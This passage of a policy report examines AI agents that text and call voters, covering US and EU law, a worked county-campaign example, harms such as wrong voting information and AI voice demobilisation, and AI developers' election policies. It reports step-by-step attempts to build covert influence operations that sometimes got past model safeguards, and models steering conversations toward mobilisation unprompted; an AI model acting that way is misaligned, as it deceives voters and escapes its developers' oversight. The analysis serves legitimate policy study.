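Landlines are the main exemption. Under the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules*, a campaign can make up to three calls with an artificial or recorded voice to a home landline in any 30 days without consent. The message must say who is calling at the start and give a phone number during or after the call. Some states are stricter. CallHub, which sells calling software, counts fourteen states where a live operator must ask permission before a recorded message plays. That count comes from the company's blog, which is a weak source for legal advice but a good reason to check state law.

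Consent to a call about voting doesn't have to be in writing. The summary of the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) suggests otherwise, but the body of the report makes clear that written consent is required only for advertising. A supporter who says "yes, you can call me" has given consent. People probably haven't consented if they only gave their number to an election office or if a data broker found it.

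Courts may disagree with the FCC, since the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) that trial judges in private lawsuits don't have to accept the agency's interpretation of the TCPA. A campaign could argue that a conversational agent isn't what Congress meant by an artificial voice in 1991, but this would be risky because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The law lets recipients sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

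Those lawsuits are probably a bigger threat to a campaign than a government fine. The FCC can't sue to collect an unpaid fine itself and has to refer the case to the Justice Department. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FCC referred nine cases between January 2018 and November 2023, and that the department actively pursued two.

### Texts and autodiallers

Texting is much less restricted because the TCPA's limits on artificial and prerecorded voices don't apply to it. The law requires consent for a text to a mobile only if the sender used an autodialler, which it defines as equipment that can store or produce phone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them.

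The definition sounds broad, and for years people sued companies whose systems only contacted numbers on a stored list. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that equipment meets the definition only if it uses a random or sequential number generator. A campaign that texts registered voters from a list it chose therefore normally falls outside the definition, even if its system sends the texts automatically.

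The FCC's simpler advice to the public is that autodialled texts need consent and manually sent texts don't. Many campaigns follow this by having a person press a button to send each text, which is called peer-to-peer texting. The button may be unnecessary after the 2021 ruling, but it is an easy way for campaigns to protect themselves if a court disagrees. It also fits how suppliers already use AI agents, since a person usually sends the first text.

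The table shows the federal position for a campaign working from a voter list without the voters' consent.

| Contact | Mobile | Home landline |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer dials and talks | Allowed | Allowed |
| An AI or recorded voice calls | Not allowed | Up to three calls in 30 days |
| A text to a number from the list | Generally allowed | Not applicable |
| A text from a true autodialler | Not allowed | Not applicable |

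The law thus allows the form of AI outreach that few people answer and blocks the one that would produce many more conversations.

### The phone companies' rules

American carriers can block even legal texts if the sender hasn't registered. They require organisations that text from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register themselves and describe each texting programme in The Campaign Registry, an industry database that covers commercial as well as political texting. Political senders usually prove who they are through Campaign Verify, a nonprofit set up for this purpose.

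This is a private system. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FCC requires phone companies to vet customers who make voice calls but has only encouraged them to vet customers who send texts. The industry's guidelines also expect organisations to have the recipient's consent, even where federal law doesn't require it. Political texting to strangers still continues on a large scale, so the carriers' decisions about what to tolerate, which they can change without a vote in Congress, may matter more to a texting campaign than the TCPA does.

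Phone companies attach a digital signature to calls, but not to texts, to confirm that the caller may use the number displayed. Calls without a full signature are more likely to be labeled "spam likely" or fail to arrive. Only about 45% of call traffic was fully signed as of early 2026.

### When a voter says stop

Anyone who has consented to automated calls or texts can withdraw that consent in any reasonable way, including by replying "stop." The FCC says campaigns "should also honor" such replies to political texts, and carriers generally expect this too.

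The rules on what a "stop" request covers are unsettled. In 2024 the FCC decided that a request should end all automated calls and texts from that sender, but it has postponed that part of the rule until 31 January 2027. The FCC's draft *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), published in September, would let callers apply a request only to the type of informational message that prompted it. The draft would also let callers name a single method for opting out.

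Banks and other businesses told the FCC that they struggle to process refusals in unusual wording. An AI agent should have little trouble with this, since software that can explain early voting in Vietnamese can also recognise "please leave me alone" as a refusal. A campaign should set up its agent to stop texting and calling when it recognises one.

### Telling people that it is a bot

No general federal rule requires campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI. The FCC proposed one in 2024 in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls*, which covered calls and texts. A bill in Congress, H.R. 1027, would require disclosure when a robocall uses AI to imitate a human.

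NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell recipients in their first message when they are talking to a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey may soon require disclosure when generative AI gives voters election information.

California's original bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower than that. It bans using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence their vote. Clearly disclosing the bot protects the sender from liability. The law defines "online" in terms of websites and apps, so it doesn't plainly cover ordinary text messages. An agent that honestly tells people where to vote also may not be deceiving them in the sense the law requires.

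It is also uncertain which message counts as the first when a person writes the opening text and an agent answers the reply. A campaign can avoid both problems by mentioning the AI in the opening text. This may make recipients less receptive, since people tend to judge AI outreach more harshly.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or people's voting behaviour. A party's agent that texts supporters to get them to the polls very probably qualifies, because it is meant to help the party win. A neutral reminder service is a harder case because it doesn't favour anyone, but it is meant to change whether people vote, and "voting behaviour" could easily include that.

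The Act exempts systems whose output voters don't see directly, such as tools that organise a campaign's administration or logistics, but not agents that talk to voters. Software that plans canvassing routes should be exempt. A turnout score that only campaign staff see probably is too, even if the campaign uses it to choose whom to contact.

Developers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. Organisations that use these systems must follow the developer's instructions and assign competent people to oversee them. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest for this category, so campaigns should check the date in the amended text. A separate duty to tell people they are dealing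 with an AI, unless this is obvious, had the same August 2026 start date. It applies to chatbots whether or not they are high-risk.

The EU's regulation on political advertising probably restricts mobilisation more. It has applied since October 2025 and defines advertising broadly enough to include messages that a party produces and sends itself. A campaign can use personal data to target online political advertising only if it collected the data directly from the people concerned and they explicitly consented to that use. It cannot build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. An American-style list, with a broker's phone numbers and an estimate of each person's party, would break all of these rules.

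European law makes it easier to send official reminders or contact a party's existing supporters than to message strangers. Official messages limited to how and when to vote fall outside the definition of political advertising, so texts like those from Finland's Ministry of Justice would be exempt. Parties can write to their members and subscribers using details those people supplied, provided they don't use personal data to decide who gets which message.

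### A local campaign with 50,000 voters

Suppose a candidate for a Wisconsin county office wants an agent to text, and then call, 50,000 registered voters.

The campaign can buy the records at the state's price of $275 and pay a data firm for phone numbers. If the firm finds mobile numbers for 75% of the list, as in Ohio, the campaign can text 37,500 people. It can also use an AI tool to sort the list by turnout score if its contracts allow the tool's supplier to handle the data.

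It should register with the carriers before sending any texts. It can then text the 37,500 without their consent, using the numbers on its list, preferably with a person pressing send. The first text should say who is writing, give the election date, mention that an AI will answer replies, and explain how to opt out. At seven cents each, the texts would cost $2,625. They would produce about 220 extra votes if they worked as well as the average cold text in a low-salience election.

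The agent can answer anyone who replies. If 1% (375 people) have a conversation with it, the agent can ask each of them whether it may call. A clear "yes" is consent, and the campaign should keep a record of it. If half agree, the agent can call about 190 mobile phones.

The campaign can't legally call the other 37,300 or so. If it did anyway, and 11% of all the mobiles on the list answered, it would have about 4,100 conversations. That would produce roughly 150 extra votes if the agent were as good as a volunteer. Those 4,100 people could each claim $500, or about $2 million in total.

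The agent may also call landlines, up to three times each in 30 days, if Wisconsin's own rules allow it. If the list has 2,000 landlines and 11% answer, that adds 220 conversations. If all 190 people who agreed to a call also pick up, the agent's lawful calls would lead to 410 conversations and bring out about 15 voters.

The campaign needs people to call everyone else. Volunteers can dial the mobiles by hand, and at 10 to 15 conversations an hour they would need between 275 and 410 hours for the 4,100 conversations that the agent isn't allowed to have. The agent can still help by drawing up the call lists, suggesting answers on a volunteer's screen and texting the address of a polling place afterwards.

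## What harm could automated mobilisation do?

Most people think higher turnout is good, and much of what attracts campaigns to automated outreach also helps voters. A text to a million strangers before a quiet local election might bring out 5,800 people who would otherwise have stayed at home. An agent can explain the rules in a language that no local volunteer speaks. Small campaigns also benefit. Higher Ground Labs, which invests in such tools, describes a candidate for governor of California whose volunteers built a canvassing app within weeks and used it to reach more than 14,000 doors. A congressional campaign with two engineers knocked on over 500,000 doors. Higher Ground Labs argues that campaigns with budgets like these could not have done this two years earlier.

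### Wrong information about voting

Someone who gets the wrong deadline from an agent may miss the chance to vote when they would otherwise have voted. The published tests cover general-purpose chatbots, not the texting agents that campaigns use, but both run on the same kind of model.

The largest test took place before the 2026 midterms. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that researchers working for her nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google search about voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races. They took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had 151,872 answers by late October.

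In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote contained an inaccurate or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten. Across questions of every kind, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, and Claude and Copilot together produced three quarters of those errors.

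The researchers also asked four questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. For the questions about voting, 32% of attempts in Spanish ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Failing to answer does less damage than giving a wrong date, but it means Spanish speakers get less help from a technology that is supposed to help people who don't speak English.

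Other tests give very different error rates. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports a 2024 test in which Meta's Llama 2 told Californians they could vote by text message. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) covers two rounds of questions, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by the company Forum AI.

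| Source | Date | Chatbots | Answers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News | 2024 | Several, including Llama 2 and Claude | About half |
| States United | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 8.2%, 6.9% |
| States United | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 0% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI | May 2026 | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok | Nearly 36% |
| Gardner | October 2026 | Seven products | 13.9% |

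Chatbots have probably improved since 2024, but the later figures don't form a trend because the questions and the marking differed. Forum AI, for instance, asked about elections in general as well as other news. The 0% is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because partway through that round Google began answering many election questions with a bare list of links, which contains no statement that could be wrong. At least 79 of the 402 answers took that form. ChatGPT wrote full answers, in which States United found no errors, but it mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of them.

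The best reply is that a campaign can make its agent much safer than a general chatbot. Higher Ground Labs reports that in California's primary, chatbots that searched the web gave current information about the race, while those relying on their training data gave outdated information. People who used BallotBot, which drew on the state's official guide, were less likely to be confidently wrong than people who read the guide themselves. When States United asked ChatGPT where to vote, it mentioned an official site 88.2% of the time, because it couldn't name a polling place without the voter's address. A campaign can tell its agent to do the same for deadlines and identification rules, and to include the official link with any answer.

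Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win does organising and fundraising for progressives, still thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. He told NPR that chatbots can give false information, and that people can get them to say "some pretty horrific things" in a candidate's voice.

If all 10,000 conversations in the Wisconsin campaign of April 2026 had included a question about how to vote, and the agent had misled people at the 5.9% rate, 590 voters would have received a harmful answer. If the agent was as good as a volunteer, the conversations brought out about 362 extra voters in a low-salience election. The errors would have cancelled that gain only if 61% of the 590 had failed to vote because of them, or 39% using the smaller gain for a high-salience election. That seems unlikely, since some of those people would have voted early, checked elsewhere or never meant to vote. But a wrong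 date in the opening text would have gone to more than a million people. A person usually writes that text, and one careful check is enough to catch the mistake.

### Discouraging people from voting

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats received a recorded call in a voice like President Biden's. It told them to save their vote for November, implying that voting in the primary would count against them later. Steve Kramer, a consultant whose firm specialises in getting out the vote, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording with AI. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, reports that Kramer told the court he had thought of the calls as his "one good deed this year" and had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

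The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression against Kramer and 13 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. Eleven of each went to the jury, which acquitted him of all 22 in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the primary was only a straw poll, because the national party hadn't approved it. They also said he hadn't impersonated anyone, because the message didn't include Biden's name and Biden wasn't a declared candidate. Those arguments would apply to few other elections, so the acquittal gives little reason to expect the same verdict in a similar case.

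Kramer lost the civil case. The League of Women Voters and three voters sued him and three companies that had helped deliver the calls. The companies settled, but Kramer never responded, and in November 2025 the court entered a default judgment against him. Free Speech For People's *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer* says the order bars him from running such schemes nationwide and calls the ruling an important precedent. Free Speech For People helped represent the plaintiffs, and it overstates the ruling's value as precedent, because in a default the court takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. In its *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire also assumed, without deciding, that private parties can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. The court's earlier refusal to dismiss the case may carry more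 weight, because two of the companies had contested the case.

Kramer owes the three voters $7,500 each and the Federal Communications Commission $6 million. According to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order* (2025), he says he will pay neither. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. Phone companies may therefore have more reason to stop such calls than the people who order them, because they have a business to protect.

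It is unclear whether the calls kept anyone at home. All three voters who sued had recognised the fake, and all three voted.

Experiments on discouraging messages are rare because tricking people out of voting is unethical and, in some states, illegal. Barton asked to use a student government election for *Keeping Out the Vote* (2012), but his university refused. Instead, he held an online mock election alongside Virginia's 2009 race for governor, with a $1,000 lottery for those who took part. Some of the 380 participants received an official-looking message with false information about the election. About 6% of those recipients voted, compared with 12% of the control group. If the message had no effect, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. The gap was concentrated among students who weren't studying politics or government. Participants who first received a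 warning about false messages voted at about the same rate as the control group.

A mock election probably exaggerates the danger, since nobody's friends or local news were talking about it. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026) studied a real one, the 2016 US presidential election, in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*. About 13,500 Americans installed software that recorded the adverts they saw in the six weeks before the vote, and the researchers later matched these people to voting records. They classified 59,771 adverts as voter suppression, including calls to boycott the election, deceptive messages, promotion of third-party candidates and attacks on a candidate from the viewer's own side. After weighting people who had and hadn't seen such adverts to match on 35 characteristics, they found that those who had were 1.86% (apparently percentage points)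 less likely to vote.

Kim and colleagues argue that people don't choose which adverts they see, so the comparison is fairer than one based on whom they follow. But advertisers chose viewers by their interests, which may predict whether someone votes, and 35 characteristics may not capture that. In *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*, an article from the lead researcher's university, Barncard adds that the adverts may have kept 4.7 million people from voting. That is about 1.9% of all Americans of voting age, so the calculation seems to treat every adult as having seen one. There is firmer evidence that non-white people in contested states and in counties where minorities form the majority saw far more of the adverts than others did.

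If Kramer's call had the same effect on everyone who got one of the nearly 10,000 calls, it kept about 190 people at home.

An AI agent that reassures worried voters could unintentionally lower turnout. Before the 2022 midterms, Cao and Athey (2024) told some of 14,000 voters that both parties oversee the counting of votes. Trust in the election rose by 5 percentage points, but turnout fell by 1.4 points, especially among moderate Republicans. Cao and Athey suggest that reassured voters felt less need to take part. If the 14,000 voters were split into two equal groups and turnout was near 50%, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so the fall could be due to chance unless the analysis was more precise.

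Automated calls could mislead voters before AI. Barton describes about 15,000 automated calls to Maryland Democrats on election day in 2010, while the polls were open. A woman's recorded voice told them that their side had already won and they could relax. AI makes it cheaper to imitate somebody voters trust and, unlike a recording, can answer a sceptical question. It may also remove a person who would have refused to place such calls. The owner of the company that placed the Maryland calls said he hadn't known what was in the recording, and that he turned down candidates who asked him for that kind of stunt.

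The same tools can also limit the damage from false messages. If a warning works in a real election as it did in a mock one, a campaign that can text all its supporters within an hour has a good defence.

### Turning out only one side

A party that reaches only its own supporters can change a result without changing anybody's mind. Conservatives did this in Kansas in 1998 with churchgoers and ordinary personal contact, and every serious campaign tries to. Automation could let parties do it on a larger scale, or give some parties tools that others lack.

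Suppose one party texts a million people before a midterm, and nine in ten of them support it. At the average effect for cold texts, 2,200 more people vote and the party's margin grows by 1,760. If the other party does the same, the gains cancel out and 4,400 more people have voted. Texting therefore harms fairness only if one side goes without it, which should be rare in a major race because texting is cheap. Republican consultants report using AI more than Democratic ones, but there is no evidence yet that this has shifted turnout in Republicans' favour.

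Lower prices also help wealthy groups less than they help campaigns that couldn't afford the old prices. Aggarwal et al. (2023) studied a digital advertising campaign that cost $8.9 million. At seven cents each, that sum would buy about 127 million texts, far more than the number of votes any American presidential candidate has ever received. A wealthy group would run out of supporters to text long before it ran out of money.

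The danger is greater in elections that few people notice. A school board race may have only one organised group, and a few hundred extra voters can decide the result. Opponents might not find out about a texting campaign until the votes were counted, because only the recipients see the messages. Anyone with a voter file and a few thousand dollars could run one now, with or without an AI agent to handle the replies.

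Some political scientists worry less about parties than about the companies that own the communication channels, because a service with tens of millions of users could remind only those it expects to vote a certain way. Facebook's 2010 message showed that a platform's reminder can increase turnout, but it went to users of every political leaning, and none of the evidence on AI outreach describes a company choosing whom to remind based on their politics.

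### Intrusion and backlash

Social pressure is the clearest example of a method that works but that people resent. Many people who got the Michigan letters listing their neighbours' voting records rang to get off the mailing list. If an agent brought up someone's voting record during a friendly chat, it might feel more like surveillance than a printed letter does, though nobody seems to have tested this.

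People are more sensitive about how they vote than about whether they do. Barton cites an experiment by Grose and Russell at the 2008 Iowa Democratic caucuses, where people declare their choice in front of their neighbours. A reminder to attend lost all its benefit when it also mentioned that the vote was public. An agent could provoke the same discomfort by revealing that it had identified or guessed which party a person supports.

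Campaigns now learn personal details directly from voters' conversations with AI agents. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that some people talk to his company's agent for hours, and that "we're listening at a scale that campaigns have never listened at before". Unlike a voter file, a chat log may record whom someone is voting for and their worries about their job or health, in their own words. Canvassers have always noted who supports their candidate, but a tick on a clipboard reveals much less. Higher Ground Labs says canvassing programmes also run their conversations with voters through AI to improve their targeting. The benefit is that candidates may learn what people want from them. None of these accounts mentions a leak or misuse of the logs, so for now this harm remains a risk.

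The evidence of backlash concerns attitudes towards the sender more than turnout. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment, people who read about outreach by AI thought worse of the organisation and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. That harm falls partly on other groups, including the next one to text the same person an honest reminder. Josh Justice of Peerly, whose texting software competes with these agents, told NPR that he considers it unethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He said a disclaimer would make it "a lot better" but would defeat the original purpose of the work. However, people can end a text conversation by ignoring it, which is easier than getting a canvasser to leave.

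### Fewer volunteers

Tom Carroll of Convos describes his product to NPR as "the greatest volunteer you've ever had". If campaigns believe him, they may stop recruiting human volunteers and lose lasting benefits that agents don't provide. Volunteers get to know each other, learn how a campaign works and may come back at the next election, or run for office themselves. They also talk to their own friends and families, who are the people most likely to listen to them.

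This argument is plausible, but there is almost no evidence for or against it. No study seems to have measured whether campaigns that adopt agents end up with fewer volunteers, or whether local parties are harmed as a result.

The limited evidence on whether automation displaces volunteers is mixed. Justice says phone banks had already shrunk as landlines died out, and that canvassing suffered as people grew wary of strangers at the door, so software may be filling a gap that volunteers had left. The California campaigns used AI to help people knock on more doors, and more than 200 people used an app built by one campaign's volunteers. American law also preserves some work for volunteers, who can dial mobile phones themselves without the consent a campaign needs to call with an AI voice. Replying to texts is the job most exposed to automation. It probably also does the least to build ties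 among volunteers, because people often do it alone, and few will miss repeatedly typing out polling place addresses.

### Which harms have the best evidence?

The table ranks the harms by strength of evidence, not by severity. Successfully keeping people from voting, for example, would be worse than sending any number of irritating texts.

| Harm | Evidence | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | Strong for errors by chatbots; nobody has counted lost votes | A great deal, because answers vary and nobody checks each one |
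| Intrusion and backlash | Moderate for resentment; weak for any fall in turnout | Detailed records of what voters say |
| Demobilisation | Strong that people attempt it; weak on how well it works | Cheap imitation of trusted people, and the ability to reply |
| One-sided mobilisation | Strong that parties do it; none that AI has made it worse | Mainly the price |
| Fewer volunteers | Almost none | Software can now do work that needed people |

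Wrong information is the harm that AI changes most. A volunteer who misremembers a deadline misleads a few dozen people, and other volunteers probably remember it correctly. But agents working for many campaigns may run on the same few models. If one of those models has learned an old registration deadline, every campaign that relies on it could repeat the mistake in the same week.

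## How should AI developers handle requests to mobilise voters?

The companies whose language models power campaigns' agents can set rules for many campaigns at once. OpenAI bans automated campaigning for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has no such ban, and its rules focus on deception.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit political campaigning, and OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that this means creating or sending campaign messages at scale. People may use ChatGPT to draft a speech or script that a person will deliver, but not to write campaign texts for mass sending, even if a person checks each text first. The ban applies to everyone, including people with no official link to a campaign. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mainly targets messages that mislead voters about who or what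 sent them, or about how to vote.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Voting information | Allowed; ChatGPT adds official links | Allowed; Claude.ai adds a link to a nonpartisan guide |
| Campaign text | Allowed if a person will deliver it; not allowed at scale | Allowed unless deceptive |
| Targeting individual voters | Not allowed for campaign messages | No specific ban since 12 November 2026 |
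| Automated outreach | Not allowed for campaigning | Allowed if it doesn't hide that it is automated |
| Impersonation | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Demobilisation | Not allowed | Not allowed if it uses deception or intimidation |

In 2024 the two companies' rules were much closer. That February, Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) described a ban on all political campaigning and lobbying. Candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that pretended to be them, and nobody could use it for targeted campaigns. Anthropic repeated the ban that October in *U.S. elections readiness* (2024).

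By April 2026 Anthropic had changed its position. Its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) lists creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should help with. One restriction on honest campaigns remained, a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that Anthropic dropped this ban from the policy that took effect on 12 November, nine days after the midterms, so it still applied during the campaign. Anthropic says in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that most of the changes only clarify existing rules, but this one removes an obstacle to how campaigns normally choose whom to contact.

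OpenAI has banned campaigning since at least January 2024. It says the limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. It revised its policies again, effective 20 November 2026, but the changes it lists are about other subjects, such as children's safety and the training of rival models.

### Safeguards for the midterms

OpenAI and Anthropic both relied on Democracy Works, a nonpartisan organisation that collects voting rules from state and local officials. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT shows the organisation's information on registration, deadlines and polling places, in several languages and with links to official sources. Anthropic showed a banner on Claude.ai that sent people to TurboVote, the organisation's guide. Using one careful source makes errors less likely, but any error in it could reach users of both chatbots.

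OpenAI announced on 20 October that its version was live. If it first appeared around then, it came too late to help people register in states such as Texas, where registration closes about a month before the election. OpenAI also refused political advertising, offered free security tools to election authorities and makers of voting machines, and took live vote counts from the Associated Press. When someone asked for a picture that might discourage voting, ChatGPT produced a cartoon so that nobody would mistake it for a photograph.

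Anthropic tested whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms, since a model's training data may be out of date. Its two main models at the time did so for 92% and 95% of more than 600 questions. The test didn't check whether the answers were right. In October, an outside test of Claude's answers about voting found an error or outdated fact in one out of three.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and on ballot measures. Reminders also raise turnout most in low-profile elections such as these, so a good answer may matter more there than in a Senate race.

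### Where the rules leave mobilisation unclear

OpenAI's definition suits persuasion, because the wording of a message that argues for a candidate shows its purpose, but the wording of a reminder to vote often doesn't. A nonpartisan group might text every registered voter the election date and a link to find their polling place. That text argues for nobody and seems to fall outside the ban. But a party can gain votes by sending the same text only to people who support it nine to one. OpenAI counts implied advocacy as campaigning but doesn't explain whether the choice of recipients can imply it. It also bans using its models to decide who should get which campaign message, but that ban covers the party's texts only if a plain reminder counts as a campaign message.

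Turnout scores, which are based largely on past voting, raise a similar problem. OpenAI bans classifying people by their "social behavior" or personal traits, but lets campaigns analyse data for their operations. Anthropic bans scoring people on their social behaviour unless they know about it or consent. Neither company says whether voting counts as social behaviour, and a strict reading would forbid scores that American campaigns have used for years.

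The two companies' rules on demobilisation also differ. A campaign might honestly tell an opponent's supporters that their candidate has broken a promise to them, hoping they stay at home. This would seem to break OpenAI's rule but not Anthropic's, which covers only deception and intimidation.

These gaps may exist partly because politicians have pressed the companies about other issues. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner wrote to technology companies in March 2026 to recommend measures against deceptive election material. An honest campaign that wants its own supporters to vote is a much less obvious concern.

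### Do the companies enforce their rules?

OpenAI enforced its campaigning ban within days of publishing it in January 2024, by cutting off access for a start-up called Delphi. Delphi had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips, for an outside group supporting him. According to The Verge's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*, which relies on The Washington Post, the group planned to try again with an open-source alternative.

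Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%, or about five conversations at most. The figures come from Claude's consumer app. A company that sells texting agents would normally build them on Anthropic's developer platform, so the analysis provides little evidence about automated campaigning.

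When violations are this rare, enforcement can easily penalise innocent users. A detector that found all five violations but also flagged one innocent conversation in a thousand would flag about 250 innocent conversations, or 50 for every real violation. Applying it only to conversations about elections would cut the false alarms to one or two. False alarms matter more since November, because Rijo notes that Anthropic may now restrict or suspend customers it suspects of a violation, whereas the old wording referred to violations it had learned of. A civic group that lost its agent on the last weekend before an election would gain little from winning an appeal after the vote.

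Anthropic also tests how Claude responds to requests about elections. It used 300 harmful requests, such as writing misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as creating campaign content. One model handled all 600 correctly and another got about one wrong. In longer simulated conversations, where someone tried step by step to build a covert influence operation, the models responded properly 90% and 94% of the time. Someone who kept trying would therefore sometimes succeed, unless Anthropic's monitoring caught them.

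Anthropic reports that state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms have used Claude to run fake accounts and invented news sites. OpenAI says it has published reports on misuse regularly since February 2024. Such reports show that the companies catch some abuse, but they can't show how much the companies miss.

Models rarely refuse to make a one-sided political argument. Chen and colleagues had seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI argue about the minimum wage or college fees for undocumented immigrants. In the first experiment, in August 2025, the models complied in every conversation. In the second, that November, they complied in all but one, in which Claude discussed both sides. The experiments tested persuasion, not mobilisation, and the models' compliance doesn't mean that the companies failed to enforce their rules. Nobody was campaigning for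 a candidate, party or ballot measure, so the task fell outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning. But the results suggest that a company that wants to prevent campaigning can't rely on the model to refuse and has to monitor how customers use it.

The models sometimes moved from persuasion to mobilisation without being told to. When told only to persuade, GPT-5 was especially likely to suggest actions such as ringing a state representative or signing a petition. People's opinions also changed more in conversations with more of these suggestions, though the model may have made the suggestions mainly to people who were already changing their minds.

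The petition experiments come closer to a test of mobilisation. Hackenburg and colleagues told models, including some from the same four companies, to get people to sign. This increased signatures, so the models must largely have complied. The researchers warn that studies of attitudes alone may overlook AI's ability to make people act on views they already hold. A developer that tests only whether a new model can change minds could miss this ability too.

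### Ban it, set conditions or leave it to the law?

A ban on automated campaign outreach is simple, and a developer can apply it without judging each campaign's honesty. It also has little effect on turnout. In the estimate for the Wisconsin texts, the agent's conversations produced about 360 of the 6,700 extra votes in a low-salience election. The opening text produced the rest, and a person could have written it. A ban also spares voters wrong answers that nobody checked, and campaigns keep a reason to recruit volunteers. OpenAI makes the related argument that AI can take over a campaign's paperwork so that its staff spend more time with voters.

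Campaigns can get around a developer's ban by switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Dean.Bot's sponsors reportedly considered something similar in 2024. A texting agent doesn't need the best model available, since BallotBot helped Californians find answers in the official guide with a small model from 2024. Once a campaign runs its own model, the developer can't monitor it, correct an outdated deadline or cut it off. Campaigns may therefore keep using AI even if a ban stops them from using the developer's models. The ban still has some effect, because suppliers that want to keep their contracts will obey it and small campaigns may lack the skills to switch.

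Supporters of conditions can reply that most of the harm comes from particular practices, such as giving false dates, pretending to be human or calling people without their consent. A developer can forbid these and allow the rest. Voters who speak Vietnamese could then still ask an agent about early voting, and the developer could still correct the agent's mistakes. The main objection is that a developer sees only what passes through its model. It can't tell whether 50,000 people agreed to a call, where a campaign got its phone numbers, or whether the campaign deleted the AI disclosure before sending a message. Strict conditions could also push careless campaigns towards open-weight models, just as a ban would.

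A developer can avoid part of this problem by checking suppliers instead of campaigns. One supplier, Convos, worked with about 50 campaigns in the first half of 2026, so a single review of how it records consent and handles opt-outs would cover all of them.

The third position is to treat AI like any other lawful campaign tool. Print shops and spreadsheet makers serve any campaign that obeys the law, and few people want them to decide which political messages are acceptable. If a handful of AI companies set stricter rules than elected lawmakers do, those companies would have considerable influence over elections. Campaigns can also avoid the companies' restrictions by using open-weight models, so the restrictions mostly burden the campaigns that choose to follow them.

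Unlike a printer, which reproduces text a campaign has already approved, an AI agent writes new text in the campaign's name and may get it wrong. If a model has learned an old registration deadline, the developer is best placed to correct it for every customer. The law also leaves gaps. No general US federal rule requires campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with AI, and in many places a campaign could lawfully send people their neighbours' voting records.

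For text messages, allowing outreach with conditions seems the best choice on present evidence. Developers would keep some oversight that they would lose under a ban, and the conditions would address harms that the law does not cover. The choice matters less for calls to American mobile phones, because the law already requires consent.

### Seven requests

The table shows how a developer could respond to seven requests under each position. The replies under "Conditions" are based on one reasonable set of conditions, but a developer could set stricter or looser ones.

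| Request | Ban on automated campaigning | Conditions | Law only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is my polling place? | Answer | Answer with an official link | Answer |
| Write a neutral reminder | Help a nonpartisan sender | Help after checking the date | Help |
| Write a partisan script for volunteers | Help | Help | Help |
| Tailor 50,000 texts from a voter file | Refuse | Help with language and practical details only | Help if the file's terms allow it |
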